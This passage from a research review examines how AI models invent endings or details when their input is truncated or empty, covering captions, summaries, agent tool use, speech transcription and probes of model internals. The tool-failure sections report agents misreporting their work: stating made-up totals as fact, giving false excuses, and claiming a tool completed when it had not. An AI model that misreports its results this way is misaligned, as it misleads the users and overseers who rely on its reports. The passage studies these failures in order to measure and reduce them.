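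The wording made little difference, though most models did slightly better with completed actions. The models were poor at recognising outcomes that the story left open. For these "unsure" cases, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.46, and none of the other five scored above 0.24, but all six scored at least 0.75 on true outcomes.

Vallurupalli and Ferraro also asked models whether the ongoing version necessarily implied the completed one, with and without the story. With the story, GPT-4o's score for "yes" cases rose from 0.37 to 0.69, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The scores without the story are hard to interpret because the correct answers were still based on it, so a model that reasonably answered "unsure" about a single sentence could be marked wrong because of events it had never read about.

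More context can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In one story, Cindy wants a puppy that she has seen advertised, and her husband surprises her by bringing it home. Without the story, GPT-4o answered that "Cindy was adopting a puppy" doesn't imply that she adopted one. When given the story, it answered that the sentence does imply this, which is incorrect according to the label.

The labels themselves sometimes cover events after the end of the text. In another story, Sam's cold turns out to be flu, and in the last sentence he has to take medicine and rest for a week. The label for "Sam healed from his cold" is "yes", so the model's answer of "no" counted as an error, even though the story ends before it is clear whether Sam recovered.

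## Documents, transcripts and logs that stop early

A model that receives only the first half of a detective novel may name the killer in its summary, even though that half doesn't reveal who it is. The model may have learned how the book ends during training, inferred the killer from clues in the first half, or picked a plausible character because detective stories usually end with the detective exposing someone.

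The same goes for a trial report without its verdict and a program log cut before its result:

| Source of the ending | Half a detective novel | Trial report without its verdict | Log cut before its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genre's usual structure | The detective exposes someone | The jury reaches a verdict | The program finishes and prints a success message |
| Memory of the same work | The killer's name, from a famous book | The real verdict in a famous case | Little to remember from a new run, except the usual wording of the message |
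| Inference from the visible part | The gardener did it, because he lied about the knife | A conviction, because the defendant confessed | A failure, because the disk was almost full |

Only the first row is a script prior. An inference can contradict the script, as when disk warnings lead a model to report that a backup failed. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) suggests that training on truncated documents may add to the problem.

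As of early December 2026, no published study appears to separate these sources or measure how often models add an ending to a story, paper or transcript that stops early. Several related tests cover parts of the question.

### Books that models already know

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, asked nine models to summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, giving them either the full text or only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described.

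When models were given only the title and author, 23% to 24% of their sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5% to 7% when they were given the full text. So even without any of the text, roughly three quarters of their sentences matched a chapter. A match doesn't prove that a sentence is correct, though, because a vague sentence can match a chapter too.

The strongest models did better than that average. Across all the prompts, 6% of GPT 5.4's sentences and 5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched no chapter. Half of the prompts supplied no text, so even if all the unmatched sentences came from those prompts, the rates without the text would be about 12% and 10%. If such a model were given half of one of these novels and its summary included the real ending, memory would be the obvious explanation.

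Hicke and colleagues found that models given the full text of a novel devoted more of their summaries to the ending than people did. When the models had only the title, this emphasis mostly disappeared, so it probably comes from the text in the prompt and not from memory of the ending. A model given half a novel might therefore dwell on the last chapter it received, but the researchers did not test this.

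Efaz, Bub and Podder (2026) come closer to the half-novel case in *MeReader*. They built a reading assistant that searches only the part of a book the reader has already reached, and ran 300 spoiler checks, 30 on each of ten small models. In one check, a reader who is 55% of the way through *1984* asks about the glass paperweight that Winston bought. The answer fails if it contains "smashed" or "hearth-stone", which come from a later scene.

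Details like these are hard to guess, so a model that produced them would probably be remembering the book. But the list of forbidden phrases also includes "fragment of coral", and the paperweight has coral inside it from the start, so an answer that reveals nothing about later events could still fail. Efaz and colleagues conclude that their boundary prevents leaks but don't report how often models leaked. Limiting the search can't remove what a model learned about *1984* in training.

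Changing the characters' names doesn't reliably stop a model from drawing on its memory of a book either. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a test on a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", although the text used a different name for him.

### Papers and transcripts with parts missing

A research paper has a familiar order, so a model that sees the question and the methods can guess that results and a conclusion follow. Models do receive papers without their endings. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, mentions a review system whose context limit usually cuts off a paper's conclusion.

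*PaperAnchor* (2026) removed the experiments and every table from papers and asked models to review what was left. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. The models are unlikely to have remembered the missing results, because the papers came out after the models' training data ended. They may have assumed that the experiments went well or relied on claims in the remaining text. The scores can't show whether any review described a missing experiment as if it were there.

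*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a test that gave a model a paper's title, then added the abstract, then the introduction, and finally the rest of the paper. When the model had only the title and was asked whether the paper had a strong research background, its answer was unrelated to the actual paper. The system also held four other papers, so the model may have mixed them up. This is one answer about one paper, and the question was not about the paper's results.

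*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example of a transcript in which a doctor and a patient mention only "the new medication". The clinical note names the drug as amitriptyline, 50 mg nightly. This detail is plausible given the genre and the visible text, since notes usually include a drug and a dose, and doctors often prescribe amitriptyline to prevent headaches. The example comes from the instructions for a model that checks notes, so it illustrates the error but doesn't measure how common it is.

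### Tool output that stops early

The evidence is better for logs and other tool output, because AI agents depend on them. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), reports from a chemistry simulator were up to 846,800 characters long, and agent software may pass on only as much as fits within a fixed limit.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with files, databases and web requests, and deliberately made some tools fail. In one kind of failure, the tool returned a plausible part of the data with no error message. In 38.3% of these runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, the highest rate for any of the nine kinds of failure. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

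The 38.3% figure is an imperfect measure of truncation. The failure was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, so the rate was probably higher among agents that received faulty data. The failure also changed the numbers in web responses instead of removing rows.

The agent that gave the wrong total treated the point where the table was cut off as the end of the table. This is almost the opposite of the mistake in the splash caption, which described an event past the end of the clip. A user who asked for the total would be misled whether the agent ignored the missing rows or invented them.

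Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents could still be correct because each task had another route to the answer. They went wrong most often when the data they had gave them a basis for a false answer. Telling them to state only values that came from a tool didn't help when the data was partial, and the rate of wrong or unsupported answers went from 38% to 40%. Kaynar and colleagues point out that this instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed its data is incomplete. When they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing, the rate rose to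 52%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer errors on a different test. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up a single value, such as an account balance, but the tool's response broke off before reaching it. The model invented a value or gave a false excuse in three to nine of the 86 cases tested with each system prompt (3.5% to 10.5%). When "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, the rate was as high as 46.5%.

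The two results are consistent. A model can still add up the numbers in half a table, but it can't infer an account balance from how events usually go. Neither study tested a missing outcome that is easy to guess. The result of a backup whose log stops after 200 lines is one example, because most backups succeed, just as most dives end in the water.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) includes an example in which Llama 4 Maverick asked to run a script and then wrote that the tool had completed, although the tool had returned no such result. The model repeated this many times. The run had broken down into a loop, so it is weak evidence about how models normally treat an unfinished log.

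### Noticing that text is missing

A model must notice a cut before it can warn anyone about it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests an easier version of this skill by giving models a complete document alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed and asking them to list the missing lines. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
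|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Models were much better at finding extra lines. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

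They suggest that the problem lies in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of its input. Attention can pick out an inserted line more easily than a missing one, which leaves nothing in the text to pick out. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning from 66.9% to 83.3%, which fits this explanation. But the placeholder also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause.

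Missing text may be harder to notice in a truncated file than in *AbsenceBench*, because the model has no complete copy to compare the file with. But the missing text is all in one block, which may make it easier to notice. Models did better on *AbsenceBench* when a larger share of the lines was gone, perhaps because more of the gaps were then next to each other. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may score much higher. Even a model that notices half a novel is missing could still supply the ending.

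### Summaries of topics that aren't there

Models are sometimes asked for information that their documents don't contain. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked them to list the information about a subtopic. They told the models to answer "No insights found" when there was nothing relevant. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the general theme but none of the documents covered it.

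Abstention rates ranged from 20.65%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations, to 71.08%, for Llama 3.1 70B on news. GPT-4o wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases. Models generally abstained less often as the number of documents grew.

A model asked to summarize an absent subtopic could list true facts about something else instead of making something up. Belem and colleagues checked over 700 points from ordinary summaries by hand and found that most of the errors were too general or off the subject. In the news summaries, fabrications accounted for between 0% and 9% of each model's errors.

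The results of the 2026 tool tests are newer but less direct. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a value or gave a false excuse in 4.7% to 8.1% of cases when the tool returned an empty result, and in 4.7% to 14.0% when the response lacked the requested field. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, the agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, gave wrong or unsupported answers in 19.8% of runs with an empty result.

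Most of these rates are lower than those for the 2024 models, which wrote unwanted summaries about 29% to 79% of the time. That doesn't show that models have improved, because noticing a missing account balance is easier than checking ten articles for a subtopic. GPT-6.1 Terra's result in the video test is another reason for caution, since the model declined only about half of the questions that the footage couldn't answer.

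### Errors late in a long summary

Long summaries tend to become less accurate towards the end. In Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, four models summarised documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens at up to 30% of the original length. The researchers broke each summary into single facts, scored from 0 to 1 how well the source supported each fact, and averaged the scores over five equal parts of the summary. They then measured the drop at the end:

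drop = average score of the first four parts − score of the last part

These are two of the models on Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens:

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.023 |

Mistral was the only one of the four models whose summaries didn't get worse at the end. Human-written summaries of news articles didn't either, so the drop isn't inevitable. Yang and colleagues found that Llama attended more to its own earlier text as it wrote the last sentence, while Mistral's attention to its own text stayed about the same. Comparing two models is weak evidence that this attention causes the drop, though. In another experiment, summarising a document in chunks and then merging the results cut Llama's drop from 0.103 to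 0.020.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Yang and colleagues' method uses the single best match in the source, so a general closing remark that draws on the whole document could score badly even if it is true. Belem and colleagues also found that later points were less accurate, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two "takeaways".

An error's position in a summary doesn't show whether it describes an event past the end of the input. The last paragraph of a summary may misstate something from the first page of a complete document, and a summary of a trial report that stops before the verdict may begin "A jury convicted the defendant". When a summary follows the order of events, an invented ending comes last, so counting errors by position can't separate it from other late errors.

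### How to test for invented endings

A sound test would use texts that no model has seen, such as unpublished stories, new trial reports and logs from fresh runs. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) came close in *FABLES*, which used 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024. They hired people who had already read the books to check each of 3,158 claims from models' summaries, but the models summarised whole books rather than books cut short.

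The tester would cut each text just before the outcome, keep the full version, and ask the model for a summary of each without hinting that anything was missing. Some cuts should fall at the end of a paragraph and others in the middle of a sentence, because a broken sentence shows that the text was cut.

Testers need the full reports as a control, because a model that always reported a missing verdict would get a perfect score on cut reports alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists 37 cases in which an AI reviewer complained that a paper lacked information it did contain.

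The main score should cover endings alone, because a summary can get a witness's name wrong and still be honest about the missing verdict:

unsupported ending rate = summaries of cut texts that state an outcome as fact ÷ all summaries of cut texts

The removed part of a document can help identify where a model's added ending came from. Suppose 100 new trial reports stop just before the verdict, and two models add a conviction to some of their summaries but never an acquittal.

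| Real verdict, in the removed part | Reports | Model A adds a conviction | Model B adds a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 70 | 42 | 54 |
| Acquitted | 30 | 18 | 6 |

Both models have an unsupported ending rate of 60%. Model A adds a conviction to 60% of the reports whatever the real verdict was, which suggests that it follows the usual pattern of such reports. Model B adds one to 77% of the reports where the real verdict was a conviction and 20% of those where it was an acquittal, so it is probably using the evidence in the visible part. The tester could check this by replacing a confession with a solid alibi and seeing whether Model B still adds a conviction.

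Neither model can have memorized these verdicts, because the reports are new. Repeating the test with famous trials would show how much memorization contributes to the summaries, especially if they included details missing from the visible text, such as the length of a prison sentence.

Deciding whether a summary states a verdict requires only the summary, so scoring should be easier than in *FABLES*. There, the best automatic judge had an F1 score of only 58.2% at finding unfaithful claims, even with the whole book to check against.

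## How a model decides to stop writing

A caption for a clip that stops while a diver is in mid-air could end after describing the flips, and a summary of a trial report without the verdict could end after the last witness's testimony. To stop there, the program has to pick the end token. That token is a candidate at every step, but it usually has a real chance of being picked only after a full stop.

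Suppose a caption has described everything visible, and after each sentence the model gives the end token a probability s. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and s stays the same, then

P(exactly k extra sentences) = (1 − s)^k × s

average number of extra sentences = (1 − s) ÷ s

With s = 0.5, a caption runs on for one extra sentence on average, and half of all captions have at least one. With s = 0.8, the average falls to a quarter of a sentence, and one caption in five runs on. Some programs always choose the most likely token instead of sampling. They stop as soon as the end token is more likely than any single word, which can happen even at s = 0.3 if every word has a probability below 0.3.

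An extra sentence may be harmless, for example if it repeats something or mentions the weather. But the most obvious thing to add after describing the flips is the splash.

### Captions with more detail than the model can see

The idea that models invent content because they fail to stop goes back to *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024), which attributes the problem to overly detailed training captions. A language model often writes these captions by combining notes from several people or specialised vision programs, so they can mention things too small for the model being trained to make out. That model then learns to write at the same level of detail whether or not it can see the details. As LLaVA, an open image model, trained on such captions, it gave the end token less and less probability at the points where the captions ended.

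Yue and colleagues also found that the image still affects when models stop writing. They first measured which parts of the input most affected LLaVA-1.5 7B's predictions. When the model predicted an ordinary word near the end of a caption, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together, but when it predicted the end token, the earlier sentences mattered far more.

With the caption kept at the same length throughout, covering the image with noise made the end token more likely. Adding a second, unrelated image made it less likely, and so did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption. The model was therefore more likely to stop when the visible text covered more of the visible image content.

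If video models work the same way, removing the splash from a clip should make the end token more likely after the caption describes the flips. A tester could check this by giving a model the same half-written caption with the full clip and then with the shortened one.

### Leaving the end token out of the loss

A model learns to write by raising the probability of the next token in its training text:

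p(next token) = exp(z(next token)) ÷ Σ exp(z(j)), summed over every token j

loss = −log p(next token)

Here z is the model's score for a token. The token probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Whenever a training caption continues after a full stop, this loss lowers the end token's probability, even if the model has already described everything it can make out.

Yue and colleagues remove that push by leaving the end token out of the sum wherever the caption continues. They keep the ordinary loss at the point where the caption ends, so the model still learns to stop there.

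Suppose that after a full stop the model gives the end token a probability of 0.5, the word "The" 0.3, and everything else 0.2. The training caption continues with "The". The ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and reducing it lowers the end token's score. The changed loss leaves out the end token, so the probability of "The" becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. Training then raises the score of "The" relative to other words without directly lowering the end token's score.

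Researchers gave four models one more round of training on 23,000 detailed captions, then tested them on 500 photographs by comparing the objects in each caption with the labelled objects in the photograph. Recall is the share of real objects that the captions mention.

| Model | Captions with invented objects | Recall | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0% → 40.2% | 77.1% → 75.7% | 100.6 → 79.7 |
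| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.2% → 36.8% | 77.3% → 75.3% | 100.9 → 85.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | 35.4% → 27.0% | 64.8% → 57.1% | 57.8 → 39.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 38.0% → 27.0% | 66.3% → 66.6% | 87.2 → 62.2 |

The captions also became shorter, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model can do better on this kind of test just by writing less. Yue and colleagues tried cutting captions off early and making the end token more likely as the model wrote. Compared with the new loss, each method either removed fewer invented objects or lost more real ones. Further training with the ordinary loss left the rate of invention about the same, so the new loss seems to do more than shorten captions. It can also reduce recall, which fell by 7.7 points for the original LLaVA.

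Another of their experiments changed the training data instead of the loss. They scored each example by how much training on it would lower the end token's probability in the middle of a text, minus how much it would raise that probability at the end. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores cut the original LLaVA's rate of captions with invented objects from 35.4% to 27.0%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised the rate to 46.6% and made captions 74% longer, although the average length of the training texts fell by less than 1%. The model was therefore not simply matching the average length of its training texts.

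All these results concern objects in still images, so they are only indirect evidence about events. Events also have an expected ending. In captions of full dives, the end token comes after the water entry and almost never after the flips, so a video model could learn to end a dive caption only once the diver is in the water. The changed loss would not correct this, because it gives the model no examples of captions that end while the diver is still in the air.

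The faulty caption from the diving test also went wrong mid-sentence, at "and finally", before the model had a real chance of producing the end token, so a fix that acts only on that token would come too late.

### Running out of things to describe

Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, as errors often do in long summaries. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is pressure to write a coherent and complete description, rather than length itself. This pressure leads a model to invent things once it has described everything it recognises.

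They tested three image models on 500 photographs and recorded how far through each caption the invented objects came:

position = place of the object in the caption ÷ length of the caption

In one experiment, researchers cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its original area. In another, they added two sentences describing the photograph to the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in both cases, and adding more description to the prompt made them appear earlier still. If length alone caused the errors, neither change should have had this effect.

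The cropping result is the more convincing of the two. When a prompt describes the main objects and then asks for other details, some of the pressure to keep writing comes from the user. The position of the invented objects also doesn't show whether their total number rose.

The cropping result is consistent with the noise experiment by Yue and colleagues if models become more likely to stop when there is less to see, but not likely enough to stop once they have described everything visible. A model that did stop at that point would just write a shorter caption for the cropped photograph.

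The invented objects weren't random either. A photograph evidently makes particular additions likely, much as a dive makes a splash likely. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each photograph, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five responses.

Their remedy provides the best evidence that length isn't the main problem. They replaced the end token of a finished caption with "There is also", which pushed the model to name objects that were probably invented. They also asked it what might lie outside the frame. They used the answers to identify suspect objects and made those objects less likely as the model wrote a new caption. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while average length barely changed (100.8 to 100.0) and recall stayed at about 80%. The changed loss improved the same model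 by about as much, but it also made the captions shorter.

A version for video could ask the model what happens next and then make the caption less likely to mention that event. It would need a way to avoid suppressing events the video shows, such as the splash when the clip includes the full dive.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided captions of 198 images into quarters and checked them against detailed human descriptions. Across six newer image models, including Qwen3-VL-8B from the sports test, captions contradicted the human description most often in the middle. In three of the models, contradictions were less common in the last quarter than in the first. Content that neither matched nor contradicted the description increased from 10.3% in the first quarter to 28.1% in the last.

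Hu and colleagues see this as an escape into vague remarks, such as a comment on the calm atmosphere. But their method also counts any detail missing from the human description as vague, unless the description contradicts it. An invented dog in the background could count as vague. The method might also classify the splash in a truncated dive as vague, since a description of the visible flips wouldn't cover the water entry.

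*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) proposes a rule for stopping sooner, also for still images. At the end of each sentence, the program measures how much the image affects the next token, compared with the prompt and the text so far, and stops writing if the image's share is below a threshold. This could remove a stock closing remark, but it might not remove the splash, because frames of a diver falling towards the water could strongly affect the word "entering".

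Training on video can add to the pressure for completeness. Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Cap*, train a captioning model with a reward for covering events:

completeness reward = reference events that the caption covers ÷ all reference events

Two more rewards measure whether the caption links events to the right people and matches sounds with what happens on screen. None of the three rewards penalizes an invented event. The filter that selected the training captions also checked only for missing or mismatched events. A caption that covered everything and added an invented event could therefore get full marks.

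The training videos last 74 seconds on average, and their captions average 504 words. This is evidence about how one model is trained on events, but Shi and colleagues did not test truncated clips. When a video includes the end of an event, a model that guesses the ending will often be right, so even a reward that penalized invented details would seldom penalize guessing.

### Training documents that lose their beginning

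Text-only models can also learn to write things that their input doesn't support. Developers usually join their training documents into one stream, with a marker at the end of each document, and cut the stream into sequences of equal length. This splits many documents into two or more pieces, and a model training on the second piece doesn't have the first as input.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* gives the example of a report about an earthquake at 7 a.m. on a Monday, followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If the text is cut between the time and the summary, the model learns to write "Monday morning" with nothing to base it on.

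The paper also uses a toy example to explain why this can do lasting harm. The first token is a fair coin flip, and each later token copies it with probability p. With p = 0.9, a model trained on whole sequences learns that the second token matches the first 90% of the time. If training always cuts off the first token, the model sees only copies, which match each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. When the model is later given a first token, it relies on that token too little.

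The paper's remedy, Best-fit Packing, splits only documents that are too long for a single sequence. It then fits the pieces together so that they fill the sequences with little wasted space. Take five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a limit of 8 tokens per sequence. Joining and cutting them breaks three documents. Packing breaks only the 14-token one, into pieces of 8 and 6, and still needs just four sequences:

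| Sequence | Contents | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First piece of the 14-token document | 8 |
| 2 | The 7-token document | 7 |
| 3 | Second piece of the 14-token document, and the 2-token document | 8 |
| 4 | The 5-token and 3-token documents | 8 |

On real text with a limit of 2,048 tokens, packing needed only 0.0024% more sequences. The researchers trained models from scratch with each method. On a set of short Python problems, the share of generated programs that used an undefined name fell from 9.52% to 3.97% with packing.

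Packing also affected when models stopped writing. When the prompt asked for a three-sentence summary of a news article, models trained the usual way wrote 4.89 sentences on average, and models trained with packing wrote 3.13. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, which cuts fewer documents, the averages were 3.72 and 3.23. This may be because cutting often separates a document's end marker from its beginning, so the model gets fewer examples of how a whole text leads up to its end. The models trained with packing may also have become better at following instructions.

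These documents were missing their beginning, not their end as in a truncated dive. Packing might make a model rely more on what its input contains, but the researchers did not test whether the model then adds fewer endings to texts that stop early.

### Learning to stop in code

Code completion gives clearer evidence that models can learn where to stop. A code editor sends a model the text before and after a gap, and the model fills the gap. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on about 100,000 gaps, with each target text ending exactly where the gap did.

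They scored each answer as written, then again after removing any lines beyond the length of the correct answer. The difference between the two scores shows how many answers were wrong only because the model kept writing. The table gives the share of exact matches on a test of 1,950 gaps.

| Model | As written | Extra lines removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 42.8% | 48.8% | 6.0 |
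| 7B, after fine-tuning | 61.4% | 61.8% | 0.4 |
| 3B, before fine-tuning | 45.7% | 52.0% | 6.3 |
| 3B, after fine-tuning | 58.5% | 59.2% | 0.7 |

After fine-tuning, removing extra lines from the answers hardly helped, so the models had learned to stop by themselves. But most of the improvement came from better code. The 7B model improved by 18.6 points in total, and it still improved by 13.0 points when extra lines were removed from its answers from both before and after fine-tuning.

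On another test, where models fill in blocks of code, better stopping explains the whole improvement. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's score from 13.4% to 32.9%, but removing extra lines from the original model's answers would have raised it to 37.6%. Fine-tuning taught the model to stop but made it slightly worse at writing the code itself.

Whether a model learns to stop depends on the training method too. Erfanian and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, the method used in Tarsier2's last training stage, with the correct code as the preferred output and a plausible mistake as the rejected one. The resulting models often wrote past the end of the gap. Models trained with ORPO, another method that learns from such pairs, did learn to stop.

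A model can also learn to stop too soon. On a test with gaps several lines long, fine-tuning lowered the 3B model's score from 27.1% to 11.0%. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which were mostly a single line. The 7B model improved on the same test.

Code completion has an advantage over captioning because the text after the gap shows where the answer should end. The original models had that text and still wrote too much, so a visible boundary isn't always enough. A truncated clip has nothing after the cut, which probably makes stopping harder to learn.

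### Transcripts of silence

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so a speech recogniser should output the end token immediately. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, often writes a sentence instead. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), it wrote text for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech.

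About a quarter of these false transcripts were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Some credited a group that makes subtitles. Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Many of the phrases belong at the end of an online video, so Whisper may be supplying the usual ending when there is no speech. The sound itself seems to matter less, since most of the false transcripts changed when the researchers changed the length of a recording.

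Other systems besides Whisper have this problem. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio, includes examples of several models writing fluent, specific transcripts of a recording with no intelligible speech.

A recording in which someone speaks and then stops is more like a truncated clip. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. A known stock phrase or a repeating loop appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. The results don't separate sounds added before the speech from sounds added after it. Part of the rise may also be because Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments.

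In a similar test, software that detects speech and removes everything else before transcription cut the rate of these errors from 21.3% to 0.2%. It works because speech sounds different from silence. A similar filter for video would have nothing to detect, because the last frame of a truncated dive looks like any other frame of a diver in the air.

Developers can also train the recogniser itself to write nothing. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, shows the danger of using only examples where the right answer is silence. One fine-tuned version of Whisper, whose training included a lot of audio without speech, became less likely to write anything at all. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3, but it also recovered only 41.1% of the stock phrases that people actually said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

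Zolkepli therefore added 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice does say phrases like "thank you for watching". He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these clips. In 32 pairs, the model trained with the clips recovered real phrases better, and in 31, it produced fewer false words on real recordings without speech.

The model he presents as the best comes from one of the two exceptions:

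| Model | False words, recordings without speech | Real phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuned without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

For this pair, the spoken phrases made the model better at transcribing speech but also more likely to write words over noise. It wrote words on only one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), but that is a small sample. It made more errors than large-v3 on ordinary speech across 58 languages.

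Whisper estimates whether a recording contains speech, but the estimate comes from the same part of the network that writes the text. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) changed that part's internal activations when the estimate suggested there might be no speech. The average rate of false transcripts fell from 31.31% to 3.74%, but Whisper also rejected 0.41% to 9.97% of real speech, depending on the model and test set.

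The same trade-off could occur in a video model if its training captions always stopped before the splash, because it might then omit the splash from full dives as well. If the model trained on both full and cut-off clips of each dive, with captions that matched what each clip showed, using the frames would help it predict the right caption.

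## Where visual evidence loses its influence inside the model

A video model can leave out a splash that the video doesn't show only if information from the frames reaches the part of the network that chooses the next word. The model may never encode the relevant signal, for example because it processes the frames too coarsely to tell rising from falling. Or it may encode the signal but give more weight to a claim in the prompt or to its expectation of how such events usually unfold. The caption is wrong in both cases, but changing the later layers could help only in the second, by strengthening a signal that is already there.

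Sethuraman and colleagues looked for both failures inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the ten models in the sports test.

### What linear probes detect

A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activations by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

P(video plays forwards) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, the probe learns w and b from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe does well on new videos, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. If the probe does badly, the information may be gone, or the model may store it in a more complicated form.

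The researchers took 1,300 videos of processes with a clear direction, such as pouring and melting, and paired each with a reversed copy. They trained the probes on 2,200 of these 2,600 videos and tested them on the other 400. They trained another set of probes to classify camera movements as zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right.

| Stage | Forwards or reversed (guessing: 50%) | Camera movement (guessing: 25%) |
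|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Connector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the direction of playback and later overrides it, but never encodes camera movement. With 400 test videos, the two late results for direction are no better than guessing. The claim about camera movement is too strong. Even 34.2% is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model seems to encode camera movement weakly throughout. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, layer 26 scores about 12 for camera movement and 6 for direction.

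The evidence that the model overrides direction is also limited, because the encoder probe and the language model probes received different inputs. The encoder probe received a summary of each moment in the video, in order, so it could compare early and late moments itself. Its 73.1% accuracy shows that the summaries together reveal the direction, but not that the encoder had already computed it. The language model probes received only the activations for the last visual token. Sethuraman and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the drop within the language model, where all the probes have the same kind of input.

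That drop could also mean that the information moved. The model begins its answer from the last token of the prompt, which comes after the visual tokens and draws on them through attention. *Causality Matters* (2025) describes attention knockout experiments, which block some tokens from drawing on others and measure how the answer changes. Blocking the links between frames harmed the answers most near layer 10, while blocking the links from the frames to the question harmed them most in the middle layers. This suggests that information about time builds up in the last frame and then passes into the question. If Qwen2.5-VL works the same way, a probe on the last visual token could fail to find the information even though the question tokens still contain it. Probing the question tokens as well would help test this.

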